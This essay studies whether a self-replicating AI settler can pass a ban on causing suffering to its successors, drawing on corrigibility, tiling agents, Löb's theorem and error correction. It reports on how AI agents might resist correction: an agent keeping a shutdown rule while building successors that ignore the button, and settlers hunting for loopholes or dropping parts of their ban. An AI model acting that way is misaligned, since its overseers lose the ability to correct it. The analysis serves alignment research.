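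In the original choice, however, the personal ban gives a worse result than the goal. The settler itself tortures nobody whichever successor it builds, so it takes the 110 units. Whether building a torturer breaks the ban by causing torture depends on how the makers wrote the ban. If it forbids only intended harm, the settler can build the successor for its output, foreseeing the torture but not intending it. Under the constitution in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, harm of this sort may be permissible. If the ban forbids causing harm, the settler can rely on a distinction between causing an evil and enabling another agent to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who drives terrorists to where they will kill a policeman, because his family will die if he refuses. On some deontological views he may do this, although he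 may not kill the policeman himself.

A settler that designs its successor is more like someone who sets a trap than like the driver, who did not create the terrorists or choose their motives. Byrnes makes a similar point in his reply to Jeremy, saying that if he built a robot to murder a friend, he would be a bad friend even though he didn't do the killing himself. He thinks this sense of responsibility might carry a duty over to successors, but he isn't sure it would survive philosophical scrutiny. A settler with ten units to gain would also have a motive to interpret its responsibility narrowly.

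A creation ban rules out the 110-unit successor directly, but it also has to cover later generations. If it forbids only building torturers, the settler could build a successor that never tortures but is willing to build one that does. The ban therefore has to require every successor to carry the whole ban, including this requirement.

### Obedience that an agent does not pass on

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give a mathematical example of an agent that follows a rule but has no reason to make its successors follow it. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let authorised parties correct, change or shut it down. Their agent has a shutdown button, a utility function U_N for its normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If the programmers press the button, the agent maximises U_S plus a correction f, which depends on its earlier action a:

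f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The correction makes the agent expect the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. This is meant to remove its motive to interfere with the button, although Soares and colleagues show that some such motives remain. The agent does shut down when the programmers press the button, but Soares and colleagues prove that it will not give up anything, however small, to make its successors shut down too.

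Their example is an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery. To add illustrative numbers, suppose software that obeys the button gives 100 units of normal utility and scores 0 on U_S after a press. Software that ignores the button gives 110 units but scores −1,000, because the machines keep running. The correction is 100 − 0 = 100 for the obedient software and 110 − (−1,000) = 1,110 for the other. After a press, the agent therefore gets 0 + 100 = 100 from the obedient software and −1,000 + 1,110 = 110 from the other. The correction cancels the whole penalty, so the agent prefers the software that ignores the button.

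This failure comes from the correction, so a differently designed ban might avoid it. The example still shows that an agent can reliably obey a rule without having any motive to pass it on. Soares and colleagues therefore separately require a corrigible agent to create only corrigible new agents. They also warn against requiring this "at all costs", because the agent might use enormous resources checking and rechecking.

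### How much risk a creation ban can allow

No settler can be certain that a successor will never cause suffering, so a creation ban that forbids any risk forbids every successor, and perhaps almost everything else. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that an AI forbidden ever to cause harm could do anything, since every act influences many later events. The philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue similarly in *The Paralysis Argument* that because people's everyday actions have large and unforeseeable long-run effects, ordinary constraints on doing harm seem to imply, absurdly, that we should do as little as possible.

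A ban that applied only when suffering was certain would be too weak, because it would allow a successor with a 99% chance of torturing someone. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute rules in general risk becoming irrelevant, becoming absurdly demanding, or permitting each of two acts but forbidding doing both.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) recommends absolute constraints for AI systems and suggests a way to handle risk. The agent estimates how seriously each act can be expected to violate its duties, rounds the estimates, and compares the acts by their value only if the rounded estimates are equal. Suppose a settler rounds to the nearest whole victim. If a successor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of torturing a thousand minds, the expected number of victims is 0.1, which rounds to zero, so the settler may build it. If the successor has the same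 chance of torturing a billion minds, the expected number is 100,000, so the settler may not build it.

Small risks still accumulate over many handovers. If each of n handovers carries an independent risk ε of loss, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, that is about 9.5%, even if every settler in the line stays within its limit. Handovers also multiply quickly if the line branches. If every settler builds two successors, the first ten generations involve 2,046 handovers, which would take only 5,000 years at 500 years per generation.

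Barrington notices a related problem, in which someone splits one forbidden killing into many acts that each carry a small, permitted risk. He suggests rounding risks more finely once an agent has already taken some risk. A line of settlers could similarly share a limit on total risk. To keep the total over 1,000 handovers to 1%, each handover could have a risk of about 1 in 100,000. If the line has no planned end, the limit for each handover has to keep falling. For example, the settlers could allow a risk of 1% divided by k(k + 1) at the kth handover, which adds up to 1% over an endless line. By the thousandth handover, the limit would be about 1 in 100 million, and eventually no settler might be able to check a successor that thoroughly.

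Perhaps the total risk doesn't matter morally. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue that constraints protect individual persons and not groups, so acceptable risks to two different people need not add up to an unacceptable one. This argument is less helpful for settlers, because the risks in a single line of handovers fall on the same victims. A mind at the thousandth star is in danger if any earlier handover lost the ban and nobody restored it.

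The 9.5% again depends on the handovers being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance the ban has a hidden design flaw, which creates a 1% chance of losing the ban at each handover, and that a ban without the flaw is never lost. The risk at the first handover is still 0.0001, but the risk over 1,000 handovers is only about 1%. The risk could also grow over time. If each handover slightly damages the settlers' ability to check the next one, so that the risk starts at 0.0001 and is multiplied by 1.01 each time, the ban is more likely than not to be lost by about the 430th handover.

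A ban that allows small risks may also discourage a settler from looking for flaws. Suppose a successor would produce 110 units but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one that will torture a thousand minds. An inspection would reveal whether it is, and the only safe alternative produces 100 units. With an inspection, the expected output is 0.9999 × 110 + 0.0001 × 100 = 109.999. Without one, it is 110. The expected number of victims rounds to zero either way, so a settler that otherwise cares only about output doesn't inspect. Barrington says that a killing should normally count against an act's value as well as violating a duty. If the settler counts suffering in the same way, it will inspect as long as sparing one victim is worth more to it than a hundredth of a unit of output. A ban on a settler's own acts therefore works better if the settler also cares about outcomes.

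### Whether it helps to understand the rule

A settler might keep a ban more reliably if it understood that the ban's purpose was to spare victims. If it also shared that purpose, it would see that building a torturer would defeat it, even if the ban's wording allowed it. It could also apply the ban sensibly in situations its makers never imagined.

Another participant in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2* answers Jeremy with an example about integrity instead of disgust. The participant expects that someone who deeply values integrity, if asked to build a successor that has it too and to work out what it should mean in new conditions, would try to pass it on and would not look for loopholes. Jeremy agrees that this could work, but he considers the instructions and the wish to follow them to be additions to a bare constraint. He says his own honesty and loyalty consist partly of concern for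 how other people fare.

But a settler could understand the purpose without sharing it. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent may know exactly what its programmers intended and still resist correction. If the settler does share the purpose, it may start to treat the ban as only a means of reducing suffering. It would then have a reason to break the ban whenever torture would prevent more suffering than it caused, as in the case of the settler that tortures a thousand minds to save a million.

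A ban that rests on a reason is also vulnerable to arguments against that reason. Barrington considers protecting humanity by giving an AI a false belief about the value of human lives, but objects that new evidence could undermine the belief. An AI with an absolute duty could accept that replacing humans with happier beings would produce more value, and still refuse to do it. A settler with an absolute ban could likewise fail to refute an ingenious argument for torture and still refuse to torture anyone.

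It is unclear whether such a duty would survive long reflection. Byrnes thinks it is probably wrong or overstated to argue that an AI's preferences about outcomes will eventually override its other preferences, since someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts their full intelligence into being one. Jeremy replies that even an enthusiastic agent will search for plans that achieve all its other goals without technically breaking its constraints. Barrington argues that training need not erode a duty if the reward itself punishes violations. But settlers would choose how to train their own successors, and a settler whose ban covers only its own actions has no reason to choose a reward that punishes torture.

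In his reply to Jeremy, Byrnes suggests that an agent could want the world to continuously retain a certain property, a desire that falls between a distant goal and a personal rule. For a settler, the property could be that no member of its line is torturing anyone. This desire would give it a reason to reject the 110-unit successor and to pass the desire on, but no reason to torture a thousand minds to save a million from another colony. Byrnes presents the idea as a toy example. A settler with this desire would still have to decide how much risk of torture to accept each time it built a successor, and what to do if torture now would prevent more torture later in its own line.

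## How an agent can trust its rewritten self

A settler that wants all its successors to avoid torture still has to judge whether a particular successor will do so. In the model by Everitt and colleagues, the agent knows the consequences of every rewrite in advance. But a real settler could read all of its successor's code and still not know what the successor would do a century later at another star.

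An agent can't check a smarter successor by working through all its decisions beforehand, because the successor is meant to find plans its maker would miss. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed that any theory of self-modification must let an agent trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, by reasoning about the successor's general properties. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Similarly, a beginner can be sure that a grandmaster will beat him at chess without being able to predict any of the moves.

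Prediction is harder still for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about. Its models of the world and of itself have to fit inside it, so both leave things out. A settler might check its successor's planning software and overlook a power-saving routine that skips the ban whenever energy runs low. The checking software is also a physical part of the settler, so a single fault in it could produce both a bad successor and a report that the successor is sound. Even without faults or missing facts, the settler would not have had time to work out what follows from the successor's code, although the code determines what the successor will do in any given situation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this computational uncertainty.

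### Three settlers that act only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals. They called this "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. Their agents use mathematical proof to decide which successors to trust.

Yudkowsky explained the reason in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his announcement of their 2013 paper. Testing a program on sample problems measures how well it does on average, which leaves a separate chance of disaster at every self-modification. A proof leaves no such chance if its axioms are true. If each handover is 0.999 reliable, a ban has a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 handovers. If settlers instead relied on proofs, checked them without error, and ran a 1% risk that their shared axioms were false, the ban would have at least a 99%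 chance of lasting, because every handover would depend on the same axioms. Yudkowsky thought proof might suit certain kinds of self-modification, at least in the early stages, because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment.

The first settler, A, builds B at one star, and B builds C at the next. All three perform an act only after proving that nobody will be tortured as a result. They write their proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

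Building B is itself an act, so A needs a proof that it is safe. A could try to reason as follows:

1. B's code ensures that B will never act without a proof in T that the act is safe.
2. Suppose B finds such a proof for some act, such as opening a mine run by a new kind of mind.
3. Then opening the mine is safe.

A can establish the first step by reading the code, without knowing anything about the mine or the proof, so the argument is consistent with the Vingean principle. The third step is harder to establish. A also uses T and would accept B's proof if it saw it, but it has to accept the proof without seeing it. For that it needs a general principle that if T proves an act safe, the act is safe, and A cannot prove this principle in T.

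### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. With □X standing for "T proves X" and ⊢ for "proves", the theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□X → X), then T ⊢ X.

To see why, let X be the claim that B's mine tortures nobody, and suppose that T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true". Logicians know how to construct a sentence, L, that amounts to "if T proves L, then the mine tortures nobody". The following argument can then be carried out inside T:

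1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, since checking a proof is mechanical.
2. From these two facts T can derive X. So if T proves L, T proves X.
3. By assumption, if T proves X, then X is true. So if T proves L, the mine tortures nobody.
4. The last sentence is L itself, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T proves L, the third step gives the conclusion that the mine tortures nobody.

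The argument requires no inspection of the mine, so it would work just as well for a mine full of tortured minds. A system that trusted all of its own proofs would therefore certify every act as safe, and A's rule would allow anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. T's proofs may still be correct, and the engineers who built A might have excellent reasons to trust T, but A cannot turn those reasons into a proof within T.

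### Trust that runs out

A could get around the obstacle by using a stronger system than B. Let T₁ be T with an extra axiom that whatever T proves about safety is true, and let T₂ be T₁ with the same kind of axiom about T₁. If A uses T₂, it can trust B to use T₁, and B can trust C to use T. But C cannot approve a successor that also uses T, so it would have to give its successor a weaker system or stop building successors.

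A line that needed 2,000 handovers could start with T₂₀₀₀, but its last settler would be in the same position as C. Starting at an infinite level wouldn't solve the problem, because mathematicians label such levels with infinite numbers called ordinals, and any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. Each settler could also prove fewer theorems than its maker, so it might have to refuse safe acts because it couldn't prove them safe.

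Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to stop this decline. One uses an endless numbered series of systems. Each system trusts the proofs of the next unless its own number encodes a proof that a much stronger theory, such as standard set theory, contradicts itself. As far as anyone knows, no number encodes such a proof, so the exception never applies. T can prove this for any particular number but not for all numbers at once, and this gap blocks Löb's argument. But the settlers come to believe that such a number exists, and therefore that standard set theory contradicts itself.

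The other method gives all the settlers the same system, with an unspecified number κ that works like a count of the remaining handovers. If C proves an act safe for κ steps, B can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps and A that it is safe for κ − 2, as long as κ is large enough. The designers can show that κ can be as large as they like without creating a contradiction, but the settlers never learn its value.

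Yudkowsky described the results as partial. In the logic he and Herreshoff used, a conclusion stays proved whatever the agent learns later. A settler studying unfamiliar minds would have to work with probabilities, and new evidence could overturn its view of which minds suffer. Yudkowsky compared the model to a description of a machine that plays perfect chess with infinite computing power. That description is far from a working chess computer, but anyone who couldn't give it would be confused about chess.

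In the discussion below the announcement, a critic doubted that work on this model would ever be relevant, since it might be just one of ten billion roughly equally likely models of AI. Yudkowsky replied that a definite model at least lets researchers state exactly what it cannot do. Researchers later dropped the model's most distinctive feature, the demand for proof.

### Expecting a good successor

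Demski and colleagues rely on AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents choose whatever they expect to give the most utility. So A now only has to expect that it could do no better by changing B, instead of having to prove that everything B does will be safe.

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. This depends on which modifications are available, since an agent might be content with its successor only because it can't improve it. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. A ban on suffering is unlikely to tile by itself. If the ban lasts only because the settler reasons in a certain way, that way of reasoning has to last too.

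Their agent's policy is in effect a table that lists an action for every possible observation. Some of the actions rewrite other entries in the table. A settler might have these two entries:

- **At launch:** change the arrival entry to "inspect every new mind before running it".
- **On arrival:** run new minds without inspecting them.

In practice this settler will inspect the minds. To describe what it does without mentioning the rewrite, Demski and colleagues replace the rewrite with a pretence that looks the same from outside. Their example is a robot that pretends to modify its circuits with a soldering iron. They then write the new action directly into the table. The launch entry becomes "pretend to make the change" and the arrival entry becomes "inspect every new mind before running it". Repeating this until no rewrites are left gives the effective policy, written eff(π) for a policy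 π. The method assumes that the process always ends with one definite table and that every rewrite is certain to work.

Their main assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An environment may reward or punish an agent for what it does, but not for how it thinks. In their examples, punishing agents for walking east would be fair, because an agent can walk another way, but punishing them for being written in C++ instead of Python would not. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for leaving themselves unmodified.

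Settlers could easily find themselves in an unfair environment. For example, the neighbour that offers to free a billion suffering minds checks the settler's code as well as its behaviour. The fairness assumption also excludes a more ordinary reason for rewriting, to get the same behaviour from a program that uses less energy.

### Choosing every action in advance

The agents in these theorems follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. The standard example is a bet with Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

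Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories would refuse. If it foresaw the bet, it would want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it has no need to rewrite itself. A settler with fewer reasons to rewrite itself would also have fewer chances to damage the ban by accident.

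In a later version of the theory, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues' Theorem 1 is that, under Policy Fairness, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The proof is short. Take any policy π that includes rewrites. Its effective policy eff(π) contains none, so working out the effective policy a second time changes nothing. The two therefore have the same effective policy, and by fairness

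E[u | π] = E[u | eff(π)],

where E[u | π] is the utility the agent expects if it follows π. For every policy with rewrites, there is an equally good one without them.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust anyone. If A, B and C count as one agent, A decides what all three will do in every situation, in a single enormous calculation. No real system could do this, and treating the three as one agent avoids the difficulty that the Vingean principle describes.

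### Deciding one action at a time

In Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each action when the situation arises, without knowing exactly what it will do in other situations. This is closer to A's position, since A has to launch B before B has made its own decisions. The new problem is that the agent's separate decisions may be poorly coordinated.

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with two buttons. An agent presses red or green, loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability it assigns to having pressed green the first time. The expected payoff is then 10q dollars for green and 5(1 − q) dollars for red, so it presses red if q is below one third. An agent that expects itself to press red can therefore press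 red both times and get $5 instead of $10.

Two generations of settlers could fall into the same trap. Suppose generations A and B must each choose between an old and a new format for recording which minds can suffer. The new format is better if both use it, but if they choose differently, neither can read the other's records. A expects B to keep the old format, so A keeps it too. If A could force B to use the new format, both would do better, so A would have a reason to modify B.

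Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with a second assumption, Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, taken alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action in that situation. In the button game, pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green looks worse to an agent that expects to press red, so the game violates the assumption.

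Under both assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action (Theorem 2). Suppose it did in some situation. By fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. By coordination, the effective policy's action in that situation must look at least as good to the agent as the self-modifying action. But the effective policy never self-modifies, so the agent has an alternative that looks at least as good, which contradicts the supposition.

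The authors say that the agent's trust in itself depends too much on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". A would trust B in much the same way, without having learned anything about B's reasoning that supported this trust.

The third theorem comes closer to what a settler needs, because it gives A a reason to trust B that depends on how B thinks. A now knows that B uses the same decision rule, though it doesn't know which actions the rule will select. The most A can achieve by forcing an action on B is to force the best one, so if A expects B to choose that action anyway, it gains nothing by interfering.

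The theorem still needs strong assumptions. A must value B's unknown choice at least as highly as it would value the best action if it knew which one that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The theorem also assumes that the two decisions fit together. Each self-modification must change only one entry in the table and must not trigger another rewrite, whereas a settler that replaces itself with a new design might change every entry at once.

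They expect they can relax this last limit but not remove it. A learning agent can't find out how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences. A's line might observe a new design for 10,000 years without learning how it behaves in a situation that first arises in year 20,000.

### Learning to trust

A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, replaces some of this perfect self-knowledge with learning. Its first result limits the effect of an error in A's estimate of how well B will choose. If the estimate is too low by at most ε, and the other assumptions of Demski and colleagues' third theorem hold exactly, then A prefers a rewrite over its best alternative by at most ε.

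The paper then considers an agent that makes decisions over many rounds and improves its estimates as it goes. Let ρₜ be the amount by which the agent prefers a given rewrite in round t, or zero if it doesn't prefer it. Under the paper's assumptions,

(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_T)/T → 0 as the number of rounds T grows.

This statement is about the average, so it would still hold if the preference were 1, its maximum, in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero in all the others. Over the first million rounds, the average would be only 0.001, but the agent would have wanted the rewrite a thousand times. That might be acceptable if the next round could correct the mistake, but a settler that deleted its ban once might never want to restore it.

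The paper gives several sets of conditions for its result. One requires that the agent's choice in one situation carry no information about its choice in another, and that the same action be best whatever the other choice is. A weaker set allows such links between choices, but the agent may then settle for a course of action that is not the best available. A third requires the agent to commit to trying every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely, to learn the value of each. It doesn't have to carry out irreversible rewrites, because it can learn their value from equivalent ordinary actions. But if torture is an available action, a settler that explored this way would have to torture repeatedly. To prevent this, its makers would first have to remove torture from the available actions, and the ban would then depend on that restriction as well as on the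 settler's values.

Each rewrite changes only one entry, as in Demski and colleagues' third theorem. The agent also has to judge the rewritten version with the same system of beliefs it uses for itself. The paper leaves open what happens when a successor has the same general structure but forms its own beliefs. B would be such a successor once it had spent centuries learning at a star that A had never visited.

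Demski now studies a related question, when one "logical inductor" should trust another, and gives less priority to perfecting decision theory, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*, his profile at a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. A logical inductor is a mathematical model of a reasoner with limited computing time. Its beliefs can be wrong, but they are hard to exploit by betting against it. In Demski's model, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress in AI. *what comes with cheap math* describes the same project as giving some idea of when recursive self-improvement can go well or badly. A second version of the MATS profile still refers to "fundamental unknowns" in how one agent can trust another, and describes an agent's trust in itself as simpler but already difficult.

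### Motives and mistakes

These theorems concern how an agent wants to change itself, and they hold for any utility function. If a settler's utility function counts torture by any later generation as a loss, then under the theorems' conditions it would have no reason to rewrite itself into a torturer. Like the earlier arguments for goal preservation, the theorems apply to bad values as well as good ones, and they don't extend a ban that covers only the settler's own conduct to its successors.

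"Never strictly prefers" also allows for ties. Suppose a settler is certain that it will never meet a particular kind of mind. Deleting the part of the ban that protects such minds would not change its expected utility, so it might delete that part while tidying its code. If it was wrong, its successors could meet those minds with no rule against torturing them.

The updateless approach could also make a settler depend too heavily on its earliest beliefs. An updateless agent judges its policies by its prior, the probabilities it starts with. A settler's prior would include its makers' first guesses about which minds can suffer. Demski and colleagues warn that if an agent has had little time to think, its prior may be almost arbitrary. They want the agent to act on what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to, but have not yet worked out how to ensure this. In *coherent care*, an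 essay he wrote while planning his next tiling theorem, Demski calls the need to supply a prior "a real cost" of the theory.

Most importantly, a settler can lose the ban without wanting to. Demski and colleagues' basic model leaves out botched rewrites, since every modification in it does exactly what the agent intends. Suppose that every settler that has the ban wants its successor to keep it, but a fault in the compiler, the program that turns a settler's design for its successor into working code, removes the ban from one copy in 5,000. Over 2,000 handovers, the chance of at least one such loss is about 33%. A better theory of self-trust would not repair the compiler. The settlers would have to copy the ban accurately and test each successor before letting it take over.

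## Copying a value specification without errors

A compiler might drop the ban from one copy in 5,000 without any settler wanting it to. Engineers have studied how to prevent such errors since the mid-twentieth century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman draw on their results in *AGI and Lock-in* and conclude that a digital civilisation could make copying errors in its values extremely unlikely, even over billions of years.

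### Voting among copies

A digital specification is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. Suppose one bit determines whether the ban covers minds that run as software, and the copying in each generation has a 0.1% chance of flipping it. The chance of at least one flip over 1,000 generations is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

Suppose every settler carries five copies of the bit. At each handover it copies all five, takes a majority vote and resets any copy that disagrees. The vote goes wrong only if at least three copies flip in the same generation. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance of this is about 10 × 0.001³, or 1 in 100 million, per generation. Over 1,000 generations, it is still about 1 in 100,000.

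The settlers have to repair the copies every generation. If they carried five copies for 1,000 generations and compared them only at the end, each copy would have a 43% chance of being wrong, and a majority vote would fail about 37% of the time.

Longer specifications need more copies, but not many more. With five copies of a million-bit specification, about ten bits would be wrong after 1,000 generations. With nine, the chance of any wrong bits would fall to about 1 in 8,000. A stored mind might take up a petabyte, which is eight billion times as much data, but 17 copies would protect it almost as well.

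Repeating every bit is wasteful, however. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, review more efficient codes for self-replicating machines that would build infrastructure on the Moon. One of the simplest, the Hamming code, adds three check bits to every four bits of data. The check bits sit at positions 1, 2 and 4 of the resulting seven. Each makes the number of 1s even within a group of four positions:

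- **Check bit 1:** positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- **Check bit 2:** positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- **Check bit 4:** positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

If the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and adding 2 and 4 gives the position of the bit to correct. At an error rate of 0.001, this code protects four bits nearly as well as keeping three copies of each, and it uses seven bits instead of twelve. By the noisy-channel theorem, suitable codes for long messages can make the chance of error as small as desired while lengthening the message by only a small constant factor.

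Real memory is also far more reliable than the memory in this example. If a given bit flips about once in 180 million years, a single copy of that bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without a flip. But keeping five copies and correcting them daily would give a petabyte of data about a 99.99% chance of surviving that long intact, as long as the settlers kept replacing worn-out hardware.

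### Computing with faulty parts

A settler also has to run the programs that copy and apply the ban, and an error in one step can corrupt every later step. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a simple remedy in which the settler splits a computation into parts, runs each part several times on different hardware, and passes only the most common result to the next part.

The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of times each operation is run. A computation with w operations therefore needs a number of runs per operation proportional to log(w), and the total number of runs grows as w log w. If a job grows from a million operations to a trillion, each operation needs only about twice as many runs.

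The machinery that counts the votes can fail too. In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann addressed this with a design that replaces each wire in a circuit with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit. A "restoring organ", built from the same unreliable parts as the rest of the circuit, shuffles the wires and takes votes among small groups of them. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) explains that the bundles need to grow only with the logarithm of the circuit's size.

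Von Neumann's argument for this modest overhead was informal, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made it rigorous, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023). The method works only if each component's error probability is below a limit, which von Neumann put at 1/6, according to *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009).

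### Errors that strike together

These methods require discrete data. A vote among five bits always gives 0 or 1, but five slightly different voltages may have no majority. Finnveden and colleagues consider this a minor restriction, because almost all AI systems today use discrete numbers and digital machines can simulate analogue ones to any precision.

But Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines would not fully meet the assumption. They would store instructions digitally but print their neural networks as analogue circuits, which might need individual fine-tuning to correct for manufacturing variations. A settler built this way could have a perfect record of its values but run them on a slightly different neural network.

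The methods also assume that errors are largely independent. Suppose that once in a million generations a single event, such as a fault in a batch of memory chips, flips all five copies of a bit. Over 1,000 generations the chance of such an event is 0.1%, a hundred times the risk from separate errors. Adding more chips from the same batch would not reduce that chance.

Reed–Solomon codes, which spacecraft use, can correct small clusters of errors. They group bits into symbols, so a burst of damage to neighbouring bits may spoil only one symbol. But no code can recover data from a computer that a meteor has destroyed. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. They expect large accidents to be rare, and usually easy to notice from visible damage or an immediate malfunction.

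Settlers could also use earlier stars as backups. If the previous star is ten light-years away, a settler can request the original text and receive it 20 years later, long before its next handover. Such repairs would greatly improve the ban's chances of surviving 2,000 handovers. But a settler that has lost its ban may not want it back, so each new version's ban has to be compared with the original before that version takes control.

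### The error threshold

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argues that self-replicating probes would break down, and suggests that this is why nobody has found an alien probe on Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. He calls the breakdown an "error catastrophe". Biologists use that term both for the loss of the information that a population copies and for the decay of the machinery that does the copying, but only the loss of information would directly erase a ban on suffering.

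Manfred Eigen analysed the loss of information in 1971, in a study of self-copying molecules. Suppose one sequence, the master sequence, reproduces σ times as fast as its faulty copies. It has L symbols, and each copying gets any given symbol wrong with probability u. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, and the master sequence can maintain itself in the population only if

(1 − u)^L × σ > 1.

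If σ is 2 and u is 0.001, the sequence can have at most about 690 symbols. Beyond this error threshold, the population loses the master sequence and drifts among other sequences. But if voting among five copies reduces u to 1 in 100 million, the limit rises to about 69 million symbols.

Early life could not easily make this improvement because of a problem known as Eigen's paradox, which *Hypercycle* describes. A molecule needed a long sequence to encode accurate copying machinery, but could not keep a long sequence intact without that machinery. A settler's makers can avoid the paradox by installing error correction before launch.

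Eigen's formula also relies on natural selection to preserve the information, because the master sequence survives by reproducing faster than its faulty copies. A ban on suffering may give settlers no such advantage. If it reduces their output by 5%, σ could be slightly below 1, and the condition would fail even with perfect copying. Selection would then favour settlers without the ban once any existed, but error correction makes them less likely to arise.

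If the ban has no effect on growth, σ is 1, and the condition fails for any error rate above zero. But the formula does not give the speed of the loss, which could be slow. With 17 copies of a petabyte specification and the same error rate of 0.001 per bit, half the settlers would still have a perfect version after about 3.6 million generations, or 1.8 billion years at 500 years per generation.

The threshold also depends on what happens to faulty copies. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, says the threshold exists only if no copying error is fatal, although *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* disputes this. Fatal errors could be useful to settlers. Ellery and Eiben raise the possibility of designing replicators that stop working after any mutation.

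For example, a successor could refuse to start unless its ban matched a checksum, a short number computed from the whole text. A copying error would then stop that successor from running instead of passing an altered ban to later generations. If each settler built two successors, the number of settlers with the ban would grow as long as fewer than half the copies contained an error.

### Errors in the hardware

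Kowald's simple model concerns the decay of machinery. Each generation of probes loses 5% of its function, so generation n works at 0.95ⁿ of the original level. Replication stops when this falls below 10%, after 45 generations. With five light-years between stars, the probes would never get further than 225 light-years from home. Their expansion would also slow, taking 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

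Kowald says this decay happens "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. His model therefore does not predict that a digitally stored ban would degrade. A probe in the 44th generation could carry a perfect copy of the ban yet barely be able to build anything.

Kowald assumes the 5% loss to illustrate the problem, and it need not occur. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, also make the proteins for new ribosomes. In mathematical models, their errors grow with each generation if their accuracy is below a critical level, but settle at a stable rate if it is above. Living cells normally stay above that level, and Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe that does too.

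Kowald expects makers not to bother with greater accuracy, because it slows replication and people who live for at most a few thousand years have little interest in distant stars. This reasoning would not apply to makers who want a ban to last for millions of years, or to settlers that plan that far ahead and can improve their own factories. Kowald also assumes that probes never change their minds or question their mission, which leaves out most of the ways a settler could lose its ban.

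Decaying hardware could still endanger the ban indirectly, because the equipment that checks the copies decays too. Suppose the error rate starts at 0.001 and rises by 1% of its current value with each generation of chips. After about 460 generations it reaches 0.1, and a vote among five copies fails nearly 1% of the time instead of once in 100 million votes. About 50 generations later, the error rate passes 1/6, and von Neumann's method no longer works.

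Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, gives reasons to take this danger seriously. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a replicating system could make about 90–96% of its own components. Marinko points out that the remaining components are the hardest to make and include semiconductors and sensors, which a settler would need to check its successors. He adds that we have almost no experience with machines older than about 50 years, and that repair systems age as well. As a precaution, a settler could regularly test its checking equipment on data with known errors, and build no successors until the equipment found them all.

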